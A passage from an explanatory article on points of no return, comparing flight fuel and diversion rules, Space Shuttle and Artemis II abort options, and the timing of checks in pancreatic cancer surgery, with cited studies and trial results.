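The Norfolk Island crew needed to check the weather again before their last chance to divert, with enough time to get the answer. When the captain asked for a report at 07:56, the reply took five minutes to come over the long-range radio. He would then have needed the weather at Nadi or Noumea, and a few minutes to decide. If the company had required a check 15 minutes before the 09:00 point, he would have learned of the 300-foot ceiling. A much earlier check would have been less useful, since the ATSB found that later forecasts gave better warning.

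Such a rule should also cover cases where no report arrives. Both crews flew on when nobody had sent them an existing report of worse conditions. If crews must turn back or divert unless they have a recent report, a lost message will result in a wasted journey rather than leave them committed to the destination.

The Antarctic crew checked repeatedly, so another check at the same time would not have saved them. They needed a margin for forecast error. Australian rules included such a margin when crews planned flights to Norfolk Island. Unless the forecast ceiling was at least 1,269 feet, far above the 484 feet needed to land, the crew had to carry enough fuel to reach another airfield or to wait. But the rules did not require pilots to apply this limit once they were in the air. The first officer thought that a crew had to divert if the forecast fell below the limit before the point of no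 return, while the captain did not. If the limit had applied in flight, the ceiling of 1,100 feet reported at 08:00 would have required the crew to divert.

The drawback is wasted flights. From 2009 to 2014, the forecast for Norfolk Island was below the planning limit while the actual weather was above it about 37% of the time. Crews who turned away on every forecast below the limit would seldom be caught by bad weather, but they would often needlessly fail to deliver their passengers.

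Extra fuel avoids much of this problem, because a crew that can still divert after a failed approach doesn't have to rely on the island's forecast. In 2014 Australia's regulator, CASA, required all passenger transport flights to its remote islands, including air ambulances, to carry enough fuel to reach another airfield. In 2017 the ATSB recommended that CASA also improve its rules and guidance on flights to other isolated airfields and on managing fuel in flight. The company gave its crews satellite communications and new guidance on unexpected bad weather, according to the ATSB's *Aircraft ditching highlights the need for good flight planning and monitoring*.

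An aircraft that cannot carry that much fuel can at least commit later. After the 2013 flight, New Zealand's air force allowed its Hercules to take off heavier, with more fuel, which moved their point of safe return from 150–180 minutes before arrival to 60–90 minutes. The US Air Force's C-17 transports usually reach theirs only 20 to 30 minutes before landing, at about the time they begin to descend, so fog has much less time to move in after that point.

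## Abort modes on the Space Shuttle and on flights to the Moon

A crew flying to Antarctica can return home only by turning back before the point of no return. Crews of NASA's Space Shuttle, which flew from 1981 to 2011, had four planned ways to end a launch early. They could use each one during only part of the roughly eight-and-a-half-minute climb, so they needed to know at every moment which ones were available.

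The Shuttle consisted of a winged orbiter with three main engines, a large external tank that fed them, and two solid-fuel boosters. The *ATO/AOA/TAL Training Manual* (McMullen, 1995), a NASA course book, divides the Shuttle's abort modes into two types. An intact abort would bring the orbiter safely back to a planned runway. A contingency abort would give the crew a chance to survive but would probably destroy the vehicle.

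### While the boosters burned

The main engines started 6.6 seconds before lift-off, while bolts still held the Shuttle to the launch pad. Computers checked the engines and shut them down if they found a fault. *Space Shuttle Abort Modes* (Whitman, 2006) reports five such shutdowns between 1984 and 1994.

NASA started the Shuttle's main engines before its solid boosters so that the computers could detect an engine fault while it was still safe to shut the engines down. The boosters could not be tested this way, because a solid booster burns until its fuel is gone. Once they ignited, the Shuttle was committed to flight.

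The crew could not begin an intact abort until the boosters had burned out and separated, a little over two minutes after lift-off. If a main engine failed before then, the crew could wait for separation, because the boosters and the other two engines kept the Shuttle climbing. They had no way to escape a booster failure.

The first Shuttle flights carried ejection seats, but a post on SpaceRef explains why they offered little protection. For about the first 10 seconds the Shuttle was too low for the parachutes to open, and after about 90 seconds the seats were useless. In between, the boosters' exhaust would have hit an ejecting astronaut as they flew past.

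### The four intact aborts

The times below are for the failure of one main engine. They are approximate and varied from flight to flight.

| Abort mode | When it was open | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Return to launch site | For a failure up to about 4 min 20 s after lift-off | Landing in Florida after about 25 minutes |
| Transatlantic landing | From before the return closed until a set speed late in the climb | Landing in Europe or Africa after about 45 minutes |
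| Abort once around | From the point where two engines could carry the Shuttle almost around the Earth | Landing in the United States after 90 to 110 minutes |
| Abort to orbit | From the point where two engines could carry it to a low but stable orbit | An early landing or a continued mission |

To return to the launch site, the Shuttle first kept flying away from Florida to use up propellant it would not need. It then flipped over to point its nose back at the launch site while still moving away, so that the engines cancelled its outward speed and then pushed it back. Finally it dropped the tank and glided to the runway. As on the Antarctic flight, any delay used fuel twice, because the engines first added outward speed and then had to cancel it.

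For a transatlantic landing, the crew turned a rotary switch and pressed a button, and the computers steered the Shuttle towards the chosen runway. The Shuttle dumped propellant from its smaller manoeuvring engines, which made it lighter and moved its centre of gravity to a safe position for gliding. NASA selected and staffed two landing sites before each launch. Each site needed a long enough runway, acceptable weather and a host country that the US State Department found acceptable.

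In an abort once around, the Shuttle entered an orbit too low to maintain. One burn of the manoeuvring engines adjusted its path, and a second brought it down after almost a full circuit of the Earth. If propellant was short, the crew could use a shallower descent, but this exposed the orbiter to heat for longer and carried a small risk that the atmosphere would not slow the orbiter enough to capture it.

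An abort to orbit was the mildest of the four. The Shuttle reached a lower orbit than planned, typically about 105 nautical miles (194 km) up, and the crew and controllers then had time to decide whether to land early or use the manoeuvring engines to climb and carry on with the mission.

### "Negative return" and the other calls

Mission control in Houston told the crew by radio when each option opened or closed. McMullen lists seven typical calls:

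- **"Two-engine"**, with the name of a landing site: the Shuttle could reach that site across the Atlantic if one engine failed.
- **"Negative return"**: the Shuttle could no longer return to the launch site.
- **"Press to ATO"** (abort to orbit): if one engine failed, the Shuttle could at least get once around the Earth, provided that the crew dumped some propellant.
- **"Single-engine OPS 3"**: if two engines failed, the crew could use the normal re-entry software instead of a contingency abort.
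- **"Press to MECO"** (main engine cutoff): if one engine failed, the Shuttle could at least get once around without the crew selecting an abort.
- **"Single-engine"**, with the name of a site: the Shuttle could reach that site if two engines failed.
- **"Single-engine press"**: the Shuttle could at least get once around if two engines failed.

Six of these calls meant that an option had become available, while "negative return" meant that the Shuttle could no longer return to Florida. It was the published limit for starting that return safely. After it, the Shuttle was moving away too fast to get back with its remaining propellant, but by then the crew normally had another way to land.

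On a sample card in the manual, a Shuttle with one engine out could land at Zaragoza, Spain, once its speed reached about 5,500 feet per second (1,680 m/s), and "negative return" came at about 8,200 feet per second (2,500 m/s). Between those speeds, it could either return to the launch site or land at Zaragoza. If the Shuttle gained 10 m/s every second, a round figure chosen for illustration, this overlap lasted about 80 seconds.

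Before each flight, analysts calculated these boundaries from the vehicle's weight, its engines' predicted performance and the needs of the mission. For example, a flight to a steeply inclined orbit passed different landing sites. NASA's *STS-1 Operational Flight Profile*, a set of abort studies for the first Shuttle flight, covered the effect of departures from the predicted performance and how the crew and people on the ground would monitor the climb.

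During the climb, controllers replaced the predictions with new calculations from a program called the Abort Region Determinator, which accounted for the actual atmosphere and the performance of the boosters and engines. It calculated how far below its target speed the Shuttle would end up after an engine failure or another serious loss of thrust. The manoeuvring engines could make up a shortfall of several hundred feet per second, but a larger one required an abort. The controllers based their calls on these calculations.

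If the radio failed, the crew could use the card, which listed the predicted speeds, and two marks on their trajectory display. Neither the card nor the marks allowed for a problem such as a stuck throttle. V1 had the same weakness in the Munich takeoff. As long as the Shuttle's radio worked, however, the controllers and their computer corrected for such problems throughout the climb.

Houston could also light the abort button in the cockpit. Without a working radio, the crew would know from the light that they needed to abort, but not which mode to choose.

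### An engine failure and a cabin leak

The best abort mode depended on what had failed. After the loss of an engine, McMullen's order of preference is an abort to orbit, a transatlantic landing, a return to the launch site, a landing at a less well-equipped overseas site, and finally a shallow abort once around. NASA chose this order to give the orbiter and crew the best chance of a safe return.

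After a cabin leak or a loss of cooling, the order of preference was return to launch site, transatlantic landing, then abort once around, because landing quickly mattered more in these cases. The return to Florida took 25 minutes and a transatlantic landing took 45, while reaching orbit would have kept the crew in a damaged spacecraft even longer.

During the overlap on the sample card, a crew that lost an engine would therefore head for Spain, and a crew whose cabin was leaking would turn back to Florida. "Negative return" mattered most to the crew with the leak, because after it they could no longer take the quickest way down. A single mark between "stop" and "go" would not have shown that the choice of abort depended on the failure.

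Whitman orders the options for engine failures differently, putting an abort once around second, ahead of a transatlantic landing. The NASA manual is the better guide to how crews trained. It also explains that the shallow version comes last because its descent was less predictable.

### The abort to orbit in 1985

Only one Shuttle crew aborted in flight. On 29 July 1985, on mission STS-51-F, Challenger's centre engine shut down five minutes and 45 seconds after lift-off. Its temperature sensors had failed, and the automatic protection acted on their false readings of overheating.

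By then Challenger could no longer return to Florida, but it was fast enough to abort to orbit on two engines. It reached an orbit of 140 nautical miles (260 km) instead of the planned 190 (350 km), and Whitman reports that the mission still met its objectives.

The situation became more dangerous when a temperature sensor on a second engine also failed. Another false shutdown could have left the Shuttle with one engine and forced the crew to attempt an emergency landing. Mission control told the crew to inhibit automatic shutdowns, and the two remaining engines kept running and took Challenger to orbit.

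The instruction was risky because, with the protection switched off, an engine with a real fault could have destroyed itself and damaged the vehicle around it. But one engine had already stopped because of bad sensors, so another bad sensor was a plausible explanation for a new alarm. A false shutdown on the launch pad delayed the launch, but one five minutes into flight could lead to the loss of the mission or the orbiter, much as a needless stop on a runway becomes more dangerous with speed.

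### Losing two or three engines

NASA's *Contingency Abort Training Manual* (1986) covers the loss of a second engine while the Shuttle could not yet reach a runway on the one remaining. That period normally ran from lift-off to a speed of about 13,000 feet per second (4,000 m/s), well over half of the climb. The procedures were meant to keep the orbiter in one piece until the crew could try to ditch it in the sea. Whitman thinks they would have had very little chance of surviving a ditching.

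The crew had to do much of the work quickly and by hand. One engine alone could not control the Shuttle's roll, so small thrusters had to take over. With automatic shutdowns inhibited, the computers did not recognise that a second engine had failed until the crew pressed that engine's shutdown button. If the crew were slow, they could lose control of the Shuttle.

The crew then had to pitch the Shuttle up steeply, dump propellant to shift its centre of gravity, and drop the external tank. A normal separation during a return to the launch site took at least 12 seconds after the engines stopped. That was too slow, so engineers provided a fast version that took about three. After separation, the crew had to pull the orbiter out of a steep fall without overstressing it.

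In some parts of the climb, losing all three engines would have taken the orbiter beyond its limits even if the crew flew the correct procedure perfectly. The *Ascent/Aborts Flight Procedures Handbook* (Jones, 2005) has a section on these "black zones", where a crew that had lost all three engines could neither stop nor continue safely.

The 1986 manual also warned crews in advance that selecting maximum throttle on a cockpit display was "an irreversible step", because they could then reduce thrust only by taking manual control.

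### Challenger, 1986

On 28 January 1986, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven crew members died. The air temperature at launch was 36°F (2°C), which was 15°F (8°C) colder than at any earlier launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reconstructed the sequence of events from film and from data the Shuttle sent to the ground.

| Seconds after booster ignition | Event |
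|---|---|
| 0.7 | Smoke comes from a joint in the right booster |
| 58.8 | The first small flame appears near the joint |
| 60.0 | Pressure in the right booster is measurably below that in the left |
| 64.7 | The flame has broken through the external tank |
| 72.2 | The strut holding the lower end of the booster gives way |
| 73.1 | The tank fails, and the orbiter breaks up |
| 110 | A safety officer destroys the two boosters, which are still flying |

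Even if a controller had understood the pressure reading as soon as it appeared, the crew would have had 13 seconds and no workable abort. A return to the launch site could begin only after the boosters separated, about a minute later.

The crew could in principle have commanded the fast tank separation. But according to the manual dated that same month, it was not viable until just before the boosters separated, when the air was thin enough. Challenger had reached its greatest aerodynamic pressure 59 seconds after ignition, about when the flame appeared.

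The last chance to stop safely was therefore just before the boosters ignited, and the first smoke appeared 0.7 seconds after ignition. As with the jammed elevator at Ypsilanti, the fault became visible only when it was too late to stop safely. The crew's safety depended on the design of the joint and the decision to launch in the cold, and quicker reactions would not have helped.

### How NASA narrowed the gaps

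The accident led NASA to reexamine failures it had treated as hopeless. According to Whitman, NASA installed a telescoping escape pole and developed a bailout procedure. Once the orbiter was gliding steadily, an autopilot could hold it level while the astronauts slid one at a time down the pole, which guided them clear of the wing, and parachuted into the sea.

NASA also prepared emergency landing sites along the east coast of North America, from South Carolina to Newfoundland, and in Bermuda. On flights that followed the coast, a crew that lost several engines might have been able to land at one of them. These sites were less well equipped than the main ones, and the crew would have had very little time to choose one.

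According to the two handbooks, contingency procedures in January 1986 ended in a ditching and had no automatic guidance. By 2005, they ended in a landing on the east coast or Bermuda, or in a bailout, and the software included automatic logic for the loss of three engines. *Space Shuttle Abort Evolution* (Henderson and Nguyen, 2011) describes many such changes to hardware and software, which NASA made as it learned more about actual flight conditions and as failures occurred.

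Some gaps remained. The crew could use the escape pole only after the boosters and tank had separated, so it would not have saved Challenger's crew. The 2005 handbook still has its section on black zones, 24 years after the first flight. The SpaceRef post argues that future designers should use escape rockets, which pull the crew away from a failing launcher, and NASA's Orion capsule has one.

### The burn that leaves Earth orbit

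Orion first carried people in April 2026, when four astronauts flew around the Moon on Artemis II. The mission's clear point of commitment was the engine burn that sent the capsule out of Earth orbit a day after launch.

Before that burn, NASA's daily agenda for the mission set aside about 23 hours in a high Earth orbit, so that the crew could test the capsule while still fairly close to home. They were to try the equipment that removes carbon dioxide from the air and fly the capsule by hand. They also had to test the emergency communications at the farthest point of the orbit before they could leave for the Moon. Apollo 8, the first crewed flight to the Moon, left Earth orbit in 1968 after only about three hours.

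Artemis II launched at 6:35 p.m. EDT on 1 April (NASA, 2026). The following evening the mission management team approved the burn to leave Earth orbit, and at 7:49 p.m. the main engine began firing for five minutes and 50 seconds (NASA, *Artemis II Flight Day 2*, 2026). The burn added 1,274 feet per second (388 m/s) (Dicht, *Orion Departs Earth Orbit*). This increased the spacecraft's speed by only about 4%, but it committed the crew to an eight-day trip unless they used the engine to return early.

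*NASA Exploration Mission 2 Mission Design*, a design study for the same mission by Craig, Berry and colleagues, compares emergency return times before and after the departure burn. From a 24-hour orbit like the one Artemis II used, an emergency return took about 21 hours on average and 61 hours at most. After the departure burn, the longest return took between 4.8 and 6.1 days, depending on the launch date. These are planning figures from 2019, so the limits for the actual flight may have differed.

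Controllers practised the decision in simulations. Smithsonian Magazine's *It’s Almost ‘All Systems Go’ for Artemis 2* describes one in which the team approached the burn with a stuck life-support valve, a nitrogen leak in the engine system and a piece of debris near the planned path. The propulsion officer first argued that there was enough nitrogen, because the engine had to fire only once. The flight director asked what the leak would do to later aborts. The officer eventually recommended "go" after concluding that the crew could get home even if the main engine never fired again.

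A burn of nearly six minutes can also stop partway, leaving the spacecraft in an orbit that was part of neither plan. For the uncrewed Artemis I, Harpold, Brown and colleagues calculated routes for this in advance. *Artemis I Off-Nominal-Trajectory Design and Optimization* describes alternate missions, ways back to the planned route after a delayed or partial burn, and returns to Earth after a critical failure.

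### A path that leads home by itself

NASA aimed the departure burn to put Orion on a free-return trajectory, which would bring it back without another large burn. The capsule passed in front of the Moon, whose gravity pulled it around the far side and sent it back towards the Earth.

Orion still needed small course corrections. NASA reports that one on the way home lasted nine seconds and changed the capsule's speed by 5.3 feet per second (1.6 m/s). Orion came within 4,067 miles (6,545 km) of the Moon and splashed down on 10 April, according to The Space Review's *Opening the path to the lunar surface*.

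For loss of the main engine, the earliest safe continuation came as soon as the burn had ended correctly, because from then on the crew would get almost all the way home without doing anything. A mission that enters lunar orbit gives up this advantage because it needs its engine to leave. Apollo 8 accepted that risk. Apollo 13 had to abandon its landing in 1970 and used the Moon's gravity to bring its crew back.

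### Six days in a spacesuit

A free return protects the crew if the engine fails, but not if the cabin leaks. The astronauts would then have to live in their spacesuits, which could keep them alive for up to six days. Officials explained in Click2Houston's *NASA officials detail Artemis II plans, life support limits* (2026) that the oxygen supply sets this limit and that engineers had sized the tanks for that emergency. Craig and colleagues also give a medical reason to hurry, since spending too long in a suit can lead to serious illness such as sepsis.

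SpaceNews' *Artemis 2s (nearly) 10-day flight around the moon* lists the departure burn at about 25.5 hours after launch and splashdown at nearly 218, so the planned trip from burn to splashdown takes about 192 hours. The suits could support the crew for 144 hours. If the cabin began to leak less than 48 hours after the burn, the free return alone would take longer than the suits could last, and the crew would have to use the engine to shorten the trip.

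The crew could return to Earth in two ways. In a direct return, the engine would cancel enough of the capsule's outward speed for it to fall back to Earth. In a faster flyby, the crew would continue around the Moon and use the engine to speed up the trip. Craig and colleagues found that a direct return was quicker if it began within 14 hours of the burn on the worst launch date they examined, or within 26 hours on the best. After that, going around the Moon was quicker, even though the crew would first travel farther from Earth.

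The study set a target of five days for the return journey, which left one day to plan it. Every return met the target on the best launch date, but on the worst, no return begun in the first 40 hours or so after the burn did, and the longest took 6.14 days. If the cabin had leaked at the wrong time on that flight, the crew could have run out of oxygen about three hours before landing, even if they had started back at once. As with the short amber light, nobody on board could have fixed this, but planners could choose another launch date or carry more propellant.

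A larger first orbit would also have helped. The study compared the 24-hour orbit with a 42-hour one, which left Orion with more propellant after the departure burn. On the worst date, the period without a five-day return shrank to about 10 hours, and the longest return fell to 5.44 days. However, the trip home before the burn took longer, about 30 hours on average instead of 21.

Emily Nelson, NASA's chief flight director, told SpaceNews that turning back saves many days only early in the flight, and that controllers would almost always prefer the free return because it involves less manoeuvring. This makes sense for most faults, but not for a cabin leak in the first two days, because the free return could then take longer than the oxygen would last.

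Artemis I showed why it helps to have a little time to check. Two hours after its departure burn, when the rocket's upper stage separated, controllers saw signs that the navigation system had failed. Natasha Peake, a flight dynamics engineer, told Smithsonian Magazine that they were "in an abort condition" and would have to bring the capsule home.

The engineers then worked out that the capsule's navigation cameras were mistaking dust from the separation for stars. They waited for the dust to clear, and the mission continued. By the figures in the design study, controllers had hours before a direct return stopped being the quickest option, although Peake warns that they must choose a way home almost immediately after a serious failure because the capsule is moving away so fast.

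## Pancreatic cancer surgery: checking before the first irreversible cut

Many surgeons who operate on pancreatic cancer have moved their most important check to a point when stopping is still safe, as with the Shuttle's engine check on the launch pad. They used to inspect the most important artery near the end of the removal, after cuts they could not undo, but now they often inspect it near the start.

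### The operation and its irreversible cuts

Surgeons remove a cancer from the head of the pancreas, its wide end, with a pancreatoduodenectomy, or Whipple's operation. They take out the head of the pancreas, the duodenum (the first part of the small intestine), the gallbladder, part of the bile duct and sometimes part of the stomach. They then join the remaining pancreas, bile duct and stomach to the small intestine.

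*Total laparoscopic pancreaticoduodenectomy with left posterior superior mesenteric artery first-approach* describes a keyhole version of the operation and places the point of no return at the division of the bile duct or of the neck of the pancreas, the narrow part next to the head. Before either cut, the surgeon can close the abdomen and leave the organs connected. Afterwards, bile and pancreatic juice have no proper route to the intestine until the surgeon builds a new one, so in practice the surgeon has to finish the operation, even if some of the cancer must stay behind.

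Whether all the cancer can come out depends largely on the superior mesenteric artery, which runs close behind the pancreas and supplies most of the small intestine. Surgeons once abandoned the removal if the tumour had reached the large vein beside this artery. According to *'Artery-first' approaches to pancreatoduodenectomy* (Sanjay, Takaori and colleagues, 2012), they can now safely cut out a piece of that vein, so the artery has become the deciding factor. Removing part of the artery is much more dangerous, and some hospitals never do it.

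The traditional order left the artery until last. *MAPLE-PD trial (Mesenteric Approach vs. Conventional Approach for Pancreatic Cancer during Pancreaticoduodenectomy)* (Hirono, Kawai and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps. The surgeon frees the duodenum and the head of the pancreas from the tissue behind them, removes nearby lymph nodes, and divides the stomach, bile duct and pancreas. The surgeon then dissects the tissue around the artery. A surgeon who finds only then that the tumour has grown around the artery can neither stop safely nor remove all the cancer, which is the equivalent of the driver's dilemma zone.

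Scans before surgery prevent many of these surprises. In *Regional pancreatoduodenectomy versus standard pancreatoduodenectomy with portal vein resection* (2020), Oba, Ito and colleagues report that they do not plan to remove a tumour that touches more than half of the artery's circumference, unless chemotherapy shrinks it considerably. But scans often miss the full spread of a tumour, and after chemotherapy they can make it look worse than it is.

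In *The Role of a "Conservative" Resection Strategy After Neoadjuvant Treatment*, Vella, Bannone and colleagues (2026) studied 76 patients whose tumours had involved an artery before chemotherapy. Scans after treatment still showed contact with an artery in 67 of them. Surgeons removed the tumour in 59 of the 76, and pathologists found no cancer in the wall of any artery.

### Reaching the artery first

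Sanjay and colleagues found six published routes for reaching the artery before the irreversible cuts. Hirono and colleagues tested one of them, the mesenteric approach, in which the surgeon begins below the colon and cuts into the sheet of tissue that carries the bowel's blood vessels. The surgeon finds the artery, clears the tissue around it up to its origin, and ties off a small branch that feeds the head of the pancreas. The surgeon then divides the stomach, bile duct and pancreas. The last step is to free the pancreas from the tissue behind it, which is traditionally done first.

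Some of the early cuts are permanent too. Surgeons using this route usually divide an artery that supplies part of the colon, and they don't reconnect it if they stop the operation there. They presumably accept this because the colon can normally draw blood from elsewhere. A cut can therefore be irreversible without being the point of no return, as long as the patient can safely live with its effects.

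If the tissue around an artery looks suspicious, the surgeon can send a sample for a frozen section, in which a pathologist freezes, slices and examines it while the patient is still under anaesthetic. The surgeon can wait for the result because the operation gets no closer to its point of no return in the meantime, whereas a pilot near V1 has no time for a second opinion.

In the series by Vella and colleagues, surgeons took such samples from around arteries and veins in 32 patients and found cancer in eight. They still removed the tumour in six of the eight by peeling the affected tissue off the artery. They abandoned the removal in 17 of the 76 patients, and at most two of those 17 can have had a positive sample. In the others, they stopped because they judged that the removal was not technically possible. The new order therefore lets surgeons decide at a better moment, but it doesn't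 give them a fixed threshold like V1.

If surgeons cannot remove the tumour, they may close the abdomen without doing anything more. If the tumour is blocking the bile duct or the stomach outlet, they may build a bypass to the small intestine, or a doctor may place a stent to hold the bile duct open. Chemotherapy is usually the next treatment.

### Clamping before cutting

Surgeons can also test the effect of some irreversible steps before taking them. Clamping a vessel stops its blood flow much as cutting it would, but the surgeon can remove the clamp.

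In a pancreatoduodenectomy, surgeons divide the gastroduodenal artery, which links the blood supply of the liver and stomach with that of the intestine. Most patients can do without it. But if the main artery to the liver and stomach is narrow at its origin, blood may be reaching the liver by flowing backwards through the gastroduodenal artery, and dividing it can deprive the liver of blood (Nawara and Albendary, 2024, *Pancreaticoduodenectomy in Patients With Coeliac or Superior Mesenteric Artery Stenosis*). About 7% of people without symptoms have such a narrowing.

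Oishi, Muroya and colleagues (2026) describe the test in *Emergency pancreaticoduodenectomy for traumatic pancreaticoduodenal injury with celiac axis stenosis*. Their patient had a torn pancreas and duodenum from a truck crash, not cancer, and a scan had shown the narrowing. The surgeons clamped the gastroduodenal artery and felt the pulse in the liver's artery weaken. They removed the clamp and cut a band of tissue that was squeezing the main artery, and the pulse returned. When they clamped the gastroduodenal artery again, the pulse stayed strong, so they went ahead with the operation. The patient went home after 34 days.

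Other tests involve a longer wait and a measurement. Egorov, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Pancreatectomy with En Bloc Superior Mesenteric Vein and All Its Tributaries Resection*, removed the main vein that drains the intestine, with all its branches, and did not rebuild it. This is safe only if the blood has already found another way out. Before cutting, they clamped the branches for 30 minutes and checked two things:

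- **The intestine:** they went ahead if it kept its normal colour, or regained it during the test, and swelled slightly at most. If only the first 30 cm or less was congested, they could remove that piece. If a longer stretch was congested, and especially if it turned blue, they considered it reasonable to stop.
- **The liver:** they used ultrasound to check that blood in the portal vein's branches was still flowing at 12 cm per second or more.

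None of the 19 patients who had this operation died from it or lost the blood supply to the liver or bowel. That is encouraging, but they were carefully selected from 903 patients over 18 years. All 19 had also passed the test, so their results cannot show how many patients it would wrongly turn away.

A larger series shows that a patient can pass a clamp test and still come to harm. *Modified artery-first approach for distal pancreatectomy with celiac axis resection* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2023) reports on a related operation on the body and tail of the pancreas, in which surgeons permanently close the usual artery to the liver. They clamped the artery first and checked, by touch or ultrasound, whether enough blood was reaching the liver by another route. In 12 of about 120 patients there was too little, and the surgeons abandoned the planned operation. Of the 106 patients who had the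 operation, 17 (16%) still had complications from poor blood supply, which can develop in the days after the check. Most were liver problems that the surgeons identified from a blood test, so some may have been mild.

Clamping a vessel can show whether the patient can manage without it, but not whether surgeons can remove the cancer, so they still need to inspect the artery. But clamping gives them a kind of safe trial that the pilots at Ypsilanti did not have.

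### How often surgeons stop

Sahlström, Nilsson and colleagues (2020), in *Surgical exploration without resection in pancreatic and periampullary tumors*, used a Swedish national registry to follow 4,568 patients who had surgery between 2010 and 2018. In 658 of them (14.4%), surgeons found a tumour they could not remove. The share hardly changed over the period, although scans were improving.

Inspecting the artery early would not have helped most of these patients. In 312, surgeons stopped only because the cancer had spread elsewhere, which they check for at the start of the operation whether or not they inspect the artery early. In 169 patients, or 3.7% of all those operated on, they stopped only because the cancer had grown into nearby arteries or veins. Others had both problems.

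That 3.7% does not measure the benefit of checking the artery first. A surgeon who finds the problem too late usually completes the operation, and the registry would then record the tumour as removed. The patients who would gain most from an earlier check are therefore counted among the completed operations.

Reported rates of abandoned operations vary widely because hospitals choose their patients differently. *Double bypass for inoperable pancreatic malignancy at laparotomy* (Ausania, Vallance and colleagues, 2012) gives a range of 4% to 13%. The rate was 22% in the series by Vella and colleagues, in which every patient's tumour had involved an artery.

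*Safety and efficacy of first arterial approach*, a study at Al-Azhar university hospitals in Egypt, reports that surgeons began by inspecting the arteries and identified 10 of 100 tumours early as impossible to remove. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show in how many of these 10 cases surgeons following the traditional order would have found this out too late.

### What randomised trials found

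Surgeons also hoped that starting at the artery would help them remove all the cancer, reduce bleeding and lengthen patients' lives. The evidence for these benefits is much weaker than the evidence that it lets surgeons decide earlier.

Pathologists call a removal complete, or R0, if they find no cancer at the edges of the specimen, and they usually require a clear margin of at least a millimetre. Three randomised trials have compared the traditional operation with one that starts near the artery.

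| | Spain | Heidelberg, Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients randomised | 176 | 50 | 360 |
| When the order was chosen | During surgery, once the tumour seemed removable | During surgery, once the tumour seemed removable | Before surgery |
| Complete removal, traditional | 77.3% | 64.7% | Similar in both groups |
| Complete removal, artery-first | 67.9% | 75.0% | Similar in both groups |

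In the Spanish trial, reported in *Does the artery-first approach improve the rate of R0 resection in pancreatoduodenectomy?*, Sabater, Cugat and colleagues hoped that going to the artery first would halve the rate of incomplete removals from 50% to 25%. The difference they found favoured the traditional order but could easily be due to chance. A rough 95% range for the effect of going to the artery first runs from 23 percentage points worse to 5 points better. Among patients with the most common type of pancreatic cancer, the rates of complete removal were 58% and 59%. Average blood loss was also not clearly different, at 303 ml with the traditional order and 344 ml with the artery-first approach.

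The Heidelberg result points the other way, but the trial was too small for it to mean much. *Conventional partial pancreatoduodenectomy versus an uncinate first, extended partial pancreatoduodenectomy approach* (Heger, Diener and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that was planned for 180 patients and stopped early because recruitment was slow. Its percentages come from 15 of 20 patients and 11 of 17. The trial also changed two things at once, because surgeons in the new group started at the artery and also removed more tissue around it. Patients in that group reported more diarrhoea a month later, a known effect of removing nerves around the artery.

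The Japanese trial, MAPLE-PD, is the best evidence on survival. Half of the patients lived at least 41.7 months after the traditional operation and 39.3 months after the artery-first one, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Mesenteric approach reduces tumor cell spillage without improving survival in pancreatoduodenectomy*. The death rates were almost equal, although the true rate after the artery-first operation could plausibly be anywhere from 24% lower to 37% higher. The artery-first operation released less tumour DNA into the blood leaving the pancreas, but the cancer came back about as often. Patients who had it also lost more blood, although tying off the feeding artery early was supposed to reduce bleeding.

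In *Mesenteric approach or conventional approach for pancreatoduodenectomy?*, Fernandes and Torres (2026) suggest that inexperience explains the extra bleeding and longer operations, because many of the 24 hospitals did not routinely use the new approach. That is plausible, but the surgeons in the Spanish trial were experienced in both techniques and did not reduce bleeding either.

Earlier studies were much more favourable to artery-first surgery. At the hospital that led MAPLE-PD, past records showed that 50.7% of artery-first patients were alive after two years, compared with 28.5% of the others. *Intraoperative strategies and techniques to achieve surgical radicality in pancreatic cancer* (Hank, Leonhardt and colleagues, 2024) supports the approach by citing a 2018 meta-analysis that found less bleeding, more complete removals and longer survival. An earlier meta-analysis had found less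 bleeding but no difference in complete removal or survival. Sabater and colleagues point out that both meta-analyses pooled only retrospective studies, in which surgeons had chosen the technique for each patient. The randomised results therefore deserve more weight.

None of the three trials tested whether looking at the artery first helped surgeons avoid futile operations. Sabater and colleagues list early detection among the advantages their trial did not confirm, but the trial could not have confirmed it, because surgeons opened the envelope naming the technique only after judging the tumour removable. The analysis also left out patients who still had visible cancer after surgery. MAPLE-PD assigned the technique before surgery, but it excluded patients who needed an artery rebuilt, and its planned outcomes did not include when surgeons decided to stop.

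The case for an earlier decision therefore rests mainly on the order of the steps. A surgeon who examines the artery before dividing the pancreas will find a problem there sooner. The number of patients who benefit is unknown. To measure it, researchers would have to take patients with tumours close to the artery, randomise them before surgery, and count how often visible cancer was left behind in each group.

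### The cost of an abandoned operation

If the surgeon stops before the point of no return, the patient still has an abdominal wound, a hospital stay and the cancer. In *Outcomes and risks in palliative pancreatic surgery*, Hofmann, Miksch and colleagues (2022) examined German records of 389 patients who had surgery but did not have their pancreatic cancer removed, including some for whom removal had never been planned.

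| | Exploration only | Bypass for both bile duct and stomach |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 127 | 105 |
| Any complication | 17.3% | 45.7% |
| Major complication | 7.1% | 23.8% |
| Typical hospital stay | 7 days | 12 days |
| Died within 30 days | 2.4% | 5.7% |

Part of the difference is probably due to differences between the patients, since those who needed a bypass were more often jaundiced. But the risk of major complications was still higher after a bypass when the researchers adjusted for general health, stents and spread to the liver. Swedish surgeons have become more reluctant to add a bypass, performing palliative surgery on 58% of patients with unremovable tumours in 2010–2013 and 42% in the following years.

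Complications can also keep patients from getting their next treatment. Among the German patients whose doctors recommended chemotherapy and whose records show whether they started it, 78% of those without complications did, compared with 55% of those with complications.

In Sweden, 15.0% of patients with unremovable tumours died within 90 days of surgery, compared with 2.8% of those who had their tumours removed. Most of that gap is probably due to the more advanced cancer rather than the decision to stop. None of the 17 patients whose operations Vella and colleagues abandoned died within 90 days, while four of the 59 who had their tumours removed died in hospital.

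An aborted operation is also emotionally hard on patients. *Understanding Surgeon Perspectives on the Management of Aborted Cancer Surgery* (Khatri and Cloyd, 2024) describes how they wake up to a sudden change in their prognosis and do not know what treatment comes next.

A patient loses most when the surgeon stops but could have removed the tumour, because removal offers the only realistic chance of a cure. In the series by Vella and colleagues, patients typically lived 25 months after a removal and 19 months after an abandoned one. Even patients whose removed tissue had cancer at its edge typically lived 26 months. The abandoned cases probably had worse tumours to begin with, so the difference overstates what surgery achieved. Still, the difference is a reason not to stop merely because the tissue around the artery looks suspicious, when a frozen section might show that it is scar.

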